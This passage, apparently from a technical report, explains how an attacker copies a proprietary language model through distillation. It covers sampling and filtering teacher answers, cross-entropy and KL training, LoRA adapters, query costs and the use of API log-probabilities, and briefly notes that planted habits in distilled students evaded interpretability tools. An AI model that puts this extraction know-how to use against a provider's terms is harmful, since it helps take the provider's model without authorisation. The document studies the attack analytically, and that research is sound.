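Ideally, the student would learn the teacher's whole distribution over answers. Yan and colleagues start from the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's, and drop the part that depends only on the teacher. This leaves

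$$-\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log q_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. Trainers instead take one recorded answer $\hat{y}$ and treat it as if the teacher would always give it. The sum then reduces to $-\log q_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)$, which is the ordinary loss for training on text.

Kim and Rush (2016) introduced the method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* and measured how much of the teacher's probability a single output holds. Always taking the likeliest next word gave outputs that held, on average, only 1.3% for German to English and 2.3% for Thai to English. A search that kept the five best candidates raised this to 2.8% and 3.8%. These outputs were single sentences, and longer answers usually have much lower probabilities. If a chat model gives every token it writes a probability of 0.9, a 500-token answer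 has a probability of $0.9^{500}$, or about $10^{-23}$.

A student can still learn a lot from one sampled answer per prompt, because it uses the same weights for all prompts. If 70% of the teacher's answers about contracts include a warning that the law varies by country, then about 70% of the records about contracts will contain it. The student can learn this rate even though no single record shows it. It can't learn in the same way how much the teacher's answers to one particular question vary.

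### Temperature and repeated answers

The decoding settings determine which answers the attacker is likely to get. At temperature $T$, the software raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the teacher's distribution unchanged. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

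Suppose the teacher is answering a question about an unsettled point of law, with a probability of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". At temperature 1, repeated answers will split 60 to 40. At temperature 0.6 they will split about 66 to 34, and under greedy decoding they will all be "yes", so the student will learn a certainty that the teacher doesn't have. Lowering the temperature reduces rare choices by a larger factor. If the split is 98 to 2, a temperature of 0.6 cuts the rarer token from 2% to about 0.15%. Shirgaonkar and colleagues set the temperature to 0 so that others could repeat their experiments, which is sensible for research but discards nearly all information about the teacher's uncertainty.

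Yan and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, using 50,000 maths answers from GPT-OSS 120B at each setting. The student's loss fell faster on the low-temperature answers, which were more alike. But the student trained on the high-temperature answers scored higher on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 83.1% against 81.7% on the 2024 problems and 76.1% against 71.9% on the 2025 problems. Training on the low-temperature answers and then the high-temperature ones, 100,000 answers in total, gave 85.2% and 81.3%. Training on 100,000 high-temperature answers gave 83.1% and 78.9%.

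The gaps between the two temperatures are small, given that each year's AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. With a different teacher and 25,000 answers, the higher temperature led to a score 3.9 points higher on the 2024 problems and 1.1 points lower on the 2025 ones. The case for temperature 1 is stronger when the goal is fidelity, because only that setting samples from the distribution the attacker is trying to copy.

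Asking the same question several times shows only roughly how the teacher's answers vary. If the teacher says "yes" 60% of the time, the share of "yes" in 16 answers will typically be off by about 12 percentage points. Sixteen answers are therefore enough to tell 60% from 95%, but not from 70%.

Yu and colleagues found that, in maths, collecting more answers to the same questions can raise accuracy about as much as adding new questions. This seems to hold for science too. Guha and colleagues collected 1, 4 or 16 answers per question while keeping the total at 31,600 examples. For science questions, the students' average scores on eight benchmarks stayed between 34.2 and 36.2, regardless of the number of answers per question or how strictly the researchers removed duplicate questions. They chose 16 because it produces a much larger dataset from a limited supply of questions.

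If the provider returns log-probabilities, the attacker can also use them to choose among several answers. Yan and colleagues favoured answers with many sentences to which the teacher gave a much higher probability than the untrained student did, reasoning that the student would learn the most from these. With 50,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, this raised the AIME scores from 83.1% to 85.0% and from 76.1% to 79.2%. The method needs only the probability of each token the teacher generated, which Yan and colleagues say many closed services provide.

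### Removing broken, repeated and refused answers

Some answers are unusable. If an answer hits the length limit and the program adds an end marker anyway, the student learns to stop in the middle of a sentence. Yan and colleagues discarded answers that were too long for the student's training and answers missing a reasoning trace or a final answer. They also removed answers in which the teacher repeated paragraphs or phrases, which happened more often at low temperatures. Students trained on such text could repeat themselves endlessly.

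Even these filters make the dataset less representative of the teacher's answers. Harder questions tend to get longer answers, so a length limit removes more of them. If the teacher repeats itself in 3% of its answers, a student that never does so is a less faithful copy, even though it is a better product. Dropping refusals, as *WizardLM* did, also makes the copy less faithful.

Removing duplicate answers can distort the data more than removing duplicate prompts. Suppose the teacher answers the same prompt 16 times. It gives the same short answer 12 times, and the other four answers disagree with it, each in different words. Deleting the repeats leaves one copy of the common answer and four answers that disagree with it.

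### Keeping only the correct answers

If a question has a known solution, the attacker can discard the teacher's wrong answers, a procedure known as rejection sampling. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) writes the rule as $\{(Q, R, A) \mid A = A^*\}$, which keeps a question $Q$ with its reasoning $R$ and answer $A$ only if the answer matches the reference $A^*$. A program can make this comparison for maths problems and can run tests on code. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) combines such rules with a language model that judges the answers. Such a judge can be quite reliable. In *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human experts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But questions in contract law often have no reference answer, and a judge weaker than the teacher may reject good answers that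 it can't assess correctly.

The effect on the data is easiest to see with invented numbers. Take 1,000 easy prompts that the teacher gets right 90% of the time and 1,000 hard ones that it gets right 10% of the time, and collect four answers to each:

| Prompts | Answers collected | Correct answers kept | Prompts with at least one answer left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy | 4,000 | about 3,600 | about 1,000 |
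| 1,000 hard | 4,000 | about 400 | about 344 |

The filtered dataset contains only correct answers, even though the teacher was right just half the time, so a student trained on it could become more accurate than a single answer from its teacher. But filtering also reduces hard prompts from half of the dataset to a tenth and removes about 656 of them entirely. Sixteen attempts per prompt would leave about 815 hard prompts with a correct answer, but would require four times as many answers from the teacher. More attempts would not help with prompts that the teacher never answers correctly.

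The loss of fidelity has a simple formula. If the teacher answers a prompt correctly with probability $r$, filtering sets the probability of every wrong answer to zero and divides the probability of every correct one by $r$. The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the teacher's is then

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \frac{p(y \mid x)}{r}\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)/r}{p(y \mid x)} = \log\frac{1}{r}$$

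This divergence is 0.11 when the teacher is right 90% of the time and 2.3 when it is right 10% of the time. The divergence from the teacher's distribution to the filtered one is infinite, because the teacher can give answers that have zero probability under the filtered distribution. The filter therefore changes the data most where the teacher is most often wrong, which is where someone looking for the teacher's vulnerabilities needs a faithful copy.

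Whether filtering makes the student more accurate is less clear. *RARE* (2025) found that it can. The teacher got up to eight attempts at each question, and students trained on the resulting answers matched or beat those trained on single attempts in all 15 comparisons, by up to 7 points. But *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that students trained on 16 answers per prompt did worse when the wrong answers were removed. The results may conflict because of how the studies handled questions that the teacher never got right. *RARE* kept the shortest wrong answer to each of these, so no question dropped out of the dataset.

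Stricter filters have also lowered students' accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) points out that a teacher can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions. The researchers removed these examples by hand, but students did 5–11% better with a check of only the final answer, which kept more examples. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) kept only questions that two teachers both got right. This cut the larger teacher's data from 1,928 examples to 1,684, and average accuracy fell.

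The amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 maths answers and filtered them in several ways, keeping 31,600 each time. Students trained on randomly picked answers averaged 41.6 across the eight benchmarks, while those trained on answers checked by a GPT model averaged 40.0. Perhaps checking skewed the set towards easy questions, as in the example above. It's also possible that a wrong answer teaches nearly as much as a right one.

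### Correct reasoning or well-ordered reasoning

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this second possibility in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They collected 4,618 correct solutions to maths problems, with full reasoning traces, from the open model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the original data and on damaged versions of it. In some versions, they changed the content of the reasoning, for example by replacing digits with random ones. For the others, they used another model to split each trace into steps, then deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other problems. These structural changes left the written solution after the trace intact.

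| Training data | Average score on four maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Same number of solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All words like "wait" and "but" removed, with their sentences | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

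Training on correct solutions raised the student's score by 9.6 points, and training on wrong ones raised it by 6.4. Training on steps taken from other problems made the student much worse than the base model, even though each step came from a correct solution. Li and colleagues conclude that students learn the structure of long reasoning, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back, more than the content of each step.

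The students also picked up surface features of their training data. After one student was trained on shuffled steps, more than 92% of its answers began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

The gap between training on correct solutions and training on wrong ones is less certain than it looks in the table. About 2.5 of the 3.2 points come from the 2024 AIME, where the student got 12 problems right after training on correct solutions and 9 after training on wrong ones. A capable teacher's wrong solution usually contains many correct steps, so the experiment doesn't show that students can learn from bad reasoning in general.

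The base model could also already do a great deal of mathematics, scoring 84.8% on the easiest benchmark. Training mostly had to teach it to use that ability in long answers. The result helps to explain why filters do so little for maths data, but a student model trained on contract-law answers that give a wrong deadline will probably learn the wrong deadline.

### Trajectories, grades, preferences and new tasks

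The teacher can also supply trajectories, which are records of its work as an agent. To fix a bug, for example, it might open a file, read the contents, edit a line, run the tests and read the results. The trajectory alternates between actions, which the teacher writes, and observations, which the tools return. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training loss that teaches the student to predict only the actions, each from everything that came before it.

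Rejection sampling works here too, by keeping only trajectories whose final code passes the tests. On complex tasks this may discard much of the data, including long trajectories that failed because of a single mistake. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* instead keeps the failed trajectories and weights each step separately, so that the student can learn from their good steps.

The teacher can also grade answers. The Frontier Model Forum includes grading and critique among the outputs that unauthorised distillers collect. For the contract-law assistant, the attacker might send the teacher an answer with a rubric that awards points for naming the right rule, applying it to the facts and mentioning exceptions. With enough graded answers, they could train a grader and use it to score any number of student answers without paying for more queries. This copies the teacher's grading standards, which its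 own answers may not always meet, since a model can mark down an omission that it often makes.

A preference record holds two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The simplest recipe in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) always labels the teacher's answer as preferred and the student's as rejected, so it needs no judge. The student trains first on the teacher's answers and then through direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. By that second stage, the student's failures can be so close to good answers that the training has little to contrast. The automatic label also favours the teacher's answer when it is wrong and the student's is right. This helps fidelity but hurts accuracy, whereas rejection sampling does the reverse.

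Finally, the teacher can write tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a problem many times and training reinforces whatever scored well. A coding task might consist of a description and a set of tests. The task doesn't include the teacher's solution, so the student may learn to solve it in quite a different way. The Frontier Model Forum describes a variant that does train the student to answer like the teacher. Both models answer the same prompts, a third model learns to tell their answers apart, and the student trains until the third model no longer can.

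### What the answers cost

A set of 25,000 answers with 500 tokens each contains 12.5 million tokens. An industrial collection of 13 million answers with 2,000 tokens each contains 26 billion. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. At the cheap end, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a price from $0.50 for a small model meant for high-volume work. The following costs are only an illustration, and don't imply that anyone collected these amounts from these models:

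| Collection | Output tokens | At $40 per million | At $0.50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 answers of 500 tokens | 12.5 million | $500 | $6.25 |
| 13 million answers of 2,000 tokens | 26 billion | $1,040,000 | $13,000 |

Prompts cost extra, at $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, so prompts of 100 tokens each would add $20 to the small collection and $10,400 to the large one. Token counts also depend on how a model divides up text. According to Anthropic, the same passage comes to about 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5.

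Discarded answers cost as much as the ones the attacker keeps. In the example with easy and hard prompts, half of the answers were wrong, so each correct one cost twice the listed price. Visible reasoning traces would raise the cost far more. On the 2024 AIME problems, the base model that Li and colleagues used averaged 825 tokens per answer before training on long traces and 15,902 afterward. At that length, 25,000 answers would contain about 400 million tokens and cost about $16,000 at the higher price.

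## Step three: training on the text with cross-entropy

The attacker now uses the file of prompts and answers to train a base model to answer like the teacher. They do this with supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to teach a model from example answers. This step needs only text, even though the aim is to copy a set of probabilities.

### How one answer changes the weights

The training program feeds the student the prompt followed by the teacher's complete answer, and the student computes a next-token distribution at every position. Because a transformer processes all the tokens in parallel, one pass yields 500 predictions for a 500-token answer. A mask blocks information from later tokens, so the prediction for the tenth token of the answer depends only on the prompt and the first nine.

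The context at each position is the teacher's text, even where the student would have predicted a different word. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training fast, but it doesn't train the student to continue from its own mistakes.

Suppose the recorded answer to the bakery question is just "Usually yes." With invented probabilities, the student's predictions might look like this:

| Text so far | Next token in the record | Student's probability | Loss |
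|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Usually | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| Prompt, "Usually" | yes | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Prompt, "Usually yes" | . | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| Prompt, "Usually yes." | End of answer | 0.80 | 0.223 |

Each loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability beside it, and the four add up to 3.036. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

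which equals $-\log q_\theta(y \mid x)$, the negative log-probability of the whole answer. The end marker counts as a token because the student has to learn when to stop.

The cross-entropy sum excludes the prompt's tokens, which the student receives only as context. The attacker or a prompt generator wrote them, so learning to produce them would not bring the student closer to the teacher. *Compress-Distill* (2026), which trained students on reasoning traces from two large open models, computes the loss on the assistant's tokens only. It also packs several short examples into one long sequence to save computing time.

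Trainers can further limit which tokens count toward the loss. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes students trained only on a teacher's reasoning traces about how to summarise a legal opinion, without the summaries. At first, these students often kept reasoning when asked for a summary. To prevent this, the researchers put the ordinary summarisation prompt before each trace and computed the loss only on the trace.

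After each batch of examples, the program works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Real training programs refine this rule by adjusting the step for each weight. A run repeats the update thousands of times, often passing through the whole dataset more than once.

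### Why text is enough in principle

At a position where only three tokens are possible, the teacher might give them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Token | Teacher, $p$ | Student, $q$ | Student's loss, $-\log q$ | Teacher's own value, $-\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.357 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.204 | 1.609 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 2.303 |
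| Average, weighted by $p$ | | | 0.887 | 0.802 |

An attacker who has only text sees one token drawn from the probabilities in the column for $p$, not the probabilities themselves. The student's loss on that token is 0.693 for A, 1.204 for B or 1.609 for C. The teacher produces A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, so over many draws the loss averages 0.887 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). That average is the cross-entropy between the teacher and the student, the same number you would calculate if you knew all six probabilities.

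To see what lowering it achieves, add and subtract $\log p$ inside the sum:

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k \;=\; -\sum_k p_k \log p_k \;+\; \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The first term on the right is the teacher's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its choice is and is 0.802 here. The second is the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \| q)$, which is 0.085. Training the student doesn't change the teacher's entropy, so any change that lowers the expected cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The expected cross-entropy reaches its minimum of 0.802 when $q = p$.

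The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logits is $q$ minus a vector that has a 1 for the recorded token and 0 for the others. If the recorded token is A, the derivatives are $-0.5$, $0.3$ and $0.2$, so the step raises A and lowers the other two. If it is C, they are $0.5$, $0.3$ and $-0.8$, so the step raises C, even though the student already gives C twice the probability that the teacher does. Yan and colleagues call such steps misleading gradients. But averaged over the teacher's draws, the derivatives are $q - p$, or $-0.2$, $0.1$ and $0.1$, so the average step raises A and lowers the other two. The misleading steps are therefore noise that cancels out over enough independent draws.

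The loss on a single draw is noisy, though, with a standard deviation of about 0.31, nearly four times the KL divergence the attacker wants to remove. Averaging 100 draws from this one position would leave a standard error of 0.03, and reducing that to a tenth of the divergence would take about 1,400 draws. An attacker who had the teacher's probabilities for this position would need to see them only once.

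An attacker can't collect 1,400 draws for every position in every answer, but the student can pool draws from similar contexts because it uses the same weights for all of them. Iyyer (2024), in *LLM security risks / detection*, a lecture at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gives an example of what a single draw leaves out. For the blank in "Bob went to the ___ to get a buzz cut", a teacher gives "barbershop" a probability of 54%, "barber" 20% and "salon" 6%. The full distribution shows the student, in one example, that the missing word is probably a noun for a place. A record containing only "barbershop" doesn't, so the student has to learn this from other sentences or have already learned it in pretraining.

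The argument also assumes fresh samples from the teacher at a temperature of 1, but a real dataset is fixed. If the only record for some context holds token B, the student minimises its loss on that record by giving B a probability of 1, even though the teacher gave it 0.2. A student with enough capacity and enough passes through the data will memorise the recorded answers in this way. The average loss on held-out answers still estimates the teacher's entropy plus the KL divergence, so when it stops falling, further training is probably fitting accidents in the sample.

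Even a student that matched the teacher's outputs perfectly might compute them differently, because cross-entropy doesn't directly constrain how the student arrives at its probabilities. There is some evidence that this matters. In experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, where students and teachers came from different model families, tools for interpreting a model's internal activations were generally far worse at detecting the planted habits in the students than in the teachers, even though the students showed those habits about as often.

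### From single tokens to whole answers

The same decomposition holds if $p$ and $q$ are distributions over complete answers. The divergence between the two then splits up by position:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}$ for an average over answers drawn from the teacher. Training token by token on the teacher's answers therefore has the same goal as matching the teacher's distribution over whole answers, which Kim and Rush called sequence-level distillation. They noted that sampling from the teacher would give an estimate of the loss, but they used a translation close to the teacher's most likely one because it worked well in practice. According to Yan and colleagues,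 recent work on long reasoning has mostly gone back to random samples.

Kim and Rush's results show what that choice does to a copy. They trained small networks to translate English into German and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation:

| Model | BLEU, likeliest word each time | BLEU, search over five candidates | Average probability of its own output |
|---|---|---|---|
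| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 1.3% |
| Student, human translations | 14.7 | 17.6 | 0.9% |
| Student, human translations plus the teacher's word probabilities | 15.4 | 17.7 | 1.0% |
| Student, teacher's translations only | 18.9 | 19.0 | 16.9% |

(The last column is for outputs produced by picking the most likely word each time.) The student that learned only from the teacher's text did much better than the one that learned from its probabilities. This doesn't mean that text is more informative. The second student was given the teacher's probabilities for each word of human translations, and it never trained on text the teacher had written.

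The text-only student also became far more certain than its teacher, giving its own output a probability of 16.9%, while the teacher gave its own 1.3%. Kim and Rush think this is why the student did so well, since a small network could concentrate on the teacher's most probable translations and ignore the rest. That suits someone who wants a good translator, but it makes the student a poor copy of the teacher's distribution.

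Training on recorded answers also works when the teacher and student divide text into tokens differently, as two models often do. The teacher's probabilities may then refer to tokens that the student doesn't have, but the student's own tokenizer can split the recorded text again. Yan and colleagues could use the ordinary cross-entropy loss even though their teacher and student came from different companies and had different vocabularies.

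### Changing every weight or training an adapter

In full fine-tuning, every weight of the student can change. For each weight, the computer has to store a gradient and the training program's running averages, often at higher precision than the weight itself. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerator chips as running the model.

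*LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the base model's weights and adds a small trainable correction to the chosen weight matrices. If $W$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the student uses

$$W' = W + \gamma B A$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can have. Training adjusts $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%.

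On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* reports training up to 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and using a third of the memory. The saving in computation is smaller because every example still passes through the frozen weights. Thinking Machines estimates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning per pass. The method suits an attacker who is targeting one domain and has little hardware. For example, *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) used it to train a student with 8 billion parameters on a larger teacher's reasoning about a financial classification task.

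The adapter may be too small to learn what the teacher's answers contain. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. With a rank of 16, the model solved 35.8% of the problems on a coding test after four passes through the data, and with a rank of 64 it solved 41.7%. A rank of 256 raised this to 49.8%, level with the best result from full fine-tuning, 49.7%. On school mathematics, rank 64 reached 62.4%, close to the 64.2% from full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that English maths problems differ less from what the base model has already learned. When they trained on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code, even rank 256 reached only 22.4%, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning.

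Thinking Machines offers a rough way to estimate whether a low-rank adapter is large enough for a dataset. Memorising a dataset takes at most about one bit per token, and networks can store about two bits per parameter. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a rank-16 adapter has about 44 million parameters, so it could hold around 88 million bits. That is easily enough for the 25,000 contract-law answers of 500 tokens each, which contain at most about 12.5 million bits. An industrial collection of 26 billion tokens would exceed the capacity of even a rank-256 adapter, which is about 1.4 billion bits.

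This arithmetic leaves out how fast an adapter learns. By the same count, Biderman and colleagues' rank-64 adapter had room for about 320 million bits, four times what their programming data required, and it still lagged behind full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines measured loss on the training data instead of test scores. They found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the adapter had enough capacity and covered all the layers. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at the same rate could be unfair to either method.

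Results from 2026 are mixed on whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning. *AdaMame* (2026), which used that tenfold difference in learning rates, reports 60.6% accuracy with LoRA and 59.2% with full fine-tuning for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on multilingual maths. But in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a rank-8 adapter did significantly worse than full fine-tuning on two hard coding tests. *SRPO* (2026) reports that a rank-128 adapter trained with on-policy distillation reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on the AIME. It also cites earlier work in which LoRA trailed by 13% after large-scale supervised fine-tuning. An attacker with a modest dataset can probably use LoRA without losing much accuracy, provided the rank isn't tiny.

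LoRA could make the student a less faithful copy of the teacher even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes evidence that LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, and that its changes concentrate in places such as the beginnings of sentences. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA students kept more of the base model's other abilities and produced a wider range of solutions, closer to the base model's range. Those traits are useful in a product, but a student that stays closer to its base model may also keep habits the teacher doesn't have. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that the two methods can produce equal scores on the training task while changing the weights in structurally different ways, and that the resulting models can behave differently on other tasks.

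### What DeepSeek's students achieved

In the best-known demonstration of what this loss can do, the same company owned the teacher and trained the students, so the distillation was authorised. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and six smaller models trained on its data. The dataset had 804,745 examples and about 4.3 billion tokens. Around 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek sampled several answers per prompt and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, some of them reused from an earlier model's training data.

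The students, which had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, trained on this dataset for two or three passes in batches of 64, or between 25,000 and 38,000 updates. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on them, though it expected that doing so would improve them substantially. General tasks made up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens, because their answers were much shorter. If the loss averages over tokens, the other tasks therefore had even more weight in training than their share of the examples.

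For comparison, DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of one of its students, by reinforcement learning instead of distillation, using maths, code and science problems. The training ran for more than 10,000 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or over 5 million attempts in total.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
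| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32B model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The distilled 32B student beat the reinforcement-learning model on all four tests, including by more than 25 points on the AIME, and scored 3 to 9.4 points below its teacher. Both 32B models started from the same base model, so its existing abilities can't explain the gap between them. The 7B student also beat the larger reinforcement-learning model on the two maths tests, but it lost on science and programming. Perhaps a small student can learn how to work through maths problems more easily than it can absorb the knowledge the other tests require.

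The students still depended on reinforcement learning, because they trained on the answers of a teacher that had gone through a great deal of it. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's training at \$294,000, not counting the base model, and only \$10,000 of that went on creating the fine-tuning data. Once somebody has trained a good teacher, a developer can save much of this money by training on its answers, which is also the attraction of a distillation attack. An outside attacker would have to buy the answers, though, and might not get the full reasoning traces that DeepSeek had.

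These scores measure the students' accuracy, not how closely they match the teacher. Because DeepSeek discarded wrong answers to the reasoning problems, the students had little chance to learn the teacher's mistakes on those problems.

### A stronger and smaller student in 2026

Training on recorded text is still a standard way to make small reasoning models. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (September 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning alone as competitive for smaller models and notes that trainers typically cut traces off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

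In January 2026, Yan and colleagues reported training a student with 4 billion parameters, an eighth as many as DeepSeek's 32B student, on 448,000 answers from GPT-OSS 120B. The student scored 88.5% on the 2024 AIME, 83.3% on the 2025 AIME and 68.4% on GPQA Diamond. On the 2024 AIME, it beat DeepSeek's students and R1 itself.

The full recipe ended with a short stage in which the student began an answer and the teacher completed it, so the teacher didn't write all the training text. This stage can't account for most of the result, because the same base model had already reached 83.1% on the 2024 AIME after ordinary training on just 50,000 maths answers.

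The base model is harder to rule out as an explanation. Yan and colleagues started from a Qwen3 model, a generation newer than the Qwen2.5 models DeepSeek used, and Qwen's developers had used distillation to build the Qwen3 family. Some of the apparent progress in copying a teacher may therefore reflect ability the student had before it was trained on GPT-OSS's answers.

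## Training on probabilities with KL divergence and on the student's own answers

The teacher's probabilities show an attacker how likely each possible token was at each position, whereas its text shows only the token it drew. In the example from step three, the teacher gave three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gave them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the teacher's probabilities, the attacker can calculate the KL divergence of 0.085 exactly, instead of estimating it from many draws, and train the student to reduce it.

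Most methods that use probabilities come from people who controlled both the teacher and the student models. Outsiders often can't apply them, and some recent research tries to get similar benefits from text alone.

### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton and colleagues call the teacher's probabilities soft targets and a single correct label a hard target. Even the very small probabilities in soft targets are informative, because their ratios show, for example, which handwritten 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. A network that reads digits might give one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and reverse those probabilities for another 2.

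This information can make up for a lot of missing training data. In a speech recognition experiment, a network trained with hard targets on 3% of the data labelled 44.5% of audio frames correctly. Accuracy rose to 57.0% when the network was trained on the same 3% with soft targets from a model trained on all the data. Training on the full dataset with hard targets gave 58.9%.

In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the images used to train a student. The soft targets for the other digits still carried some information about what a 3 looks like. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although they chose the correction that gave the best test results. Probabilities might therefore help a student with questions missing from the attacker's prompts, but recognising ten digits is far simpler than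 modelling language.

Very small probabilities have almost no effect on the ordinary loss. To give them more influence, Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature $T$ for both models during training:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

This is the same operation as changing the temperature when sampling, but here it changes the training targets instead of the text. At a temperature of 2, the running example becomes:

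| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, $T = 1$ | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Teacher, $T = 2$ | 0.523 | 0.279 | 0.198 |
| Student, $T = 1$ | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Student, $T = 2$ | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 |

The full loss combines the softened targets with the correct label $y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -T^2 \sum_k p_k^{(T)} \log q_k^{(T)} \;-\; \lambda \log q_y$$

The factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in balance. Without it, the gradient of the soft term with respect to each logit is $(q_k^{(T)} - p_k^{(T)})/T$, and softening shrinks the difference in the brackets by roughly another factor of $T$, so raising the temperature would weaken the soft targets relative to the label. In the example, the KL divergence at a temperature of 2 is 0.025, and multiplying it by 4 gives 0.098, close to the original 0.085.

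At very high temperatures, minimizing the loss amounts to matching the two models' logits directly, so very unlikely options count as much as likely ones. A very small student, with 30 units in each layer, did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. Students with at least 300 units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

### What an outsider can get

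Attackers rarely receive the whole distribution. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 and Claude as models that give outsiders only text. Some services have offered more than text, and Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) chose GPT-3.5-turbo as a teacher because its API returned probabilities for several candidate words (*"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*).

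Suppose the service returns only the top two probabilities, 0.7 and 0.2. If the attacker rescales them to add up to one, the target becomes (0.778, 0.222, 0). A student that matches it perfectly will never produce token C, which the teacher produces a tenth of the time. The attacker can avoid this by training the student to give the missing tokens the remaining probability of 0.1 in total. This recovers the teacher's distribution when there are only three tokens, but with 100,000 the attacker still doesn't know how the teacher divides the 0.1 among the other 99,998.

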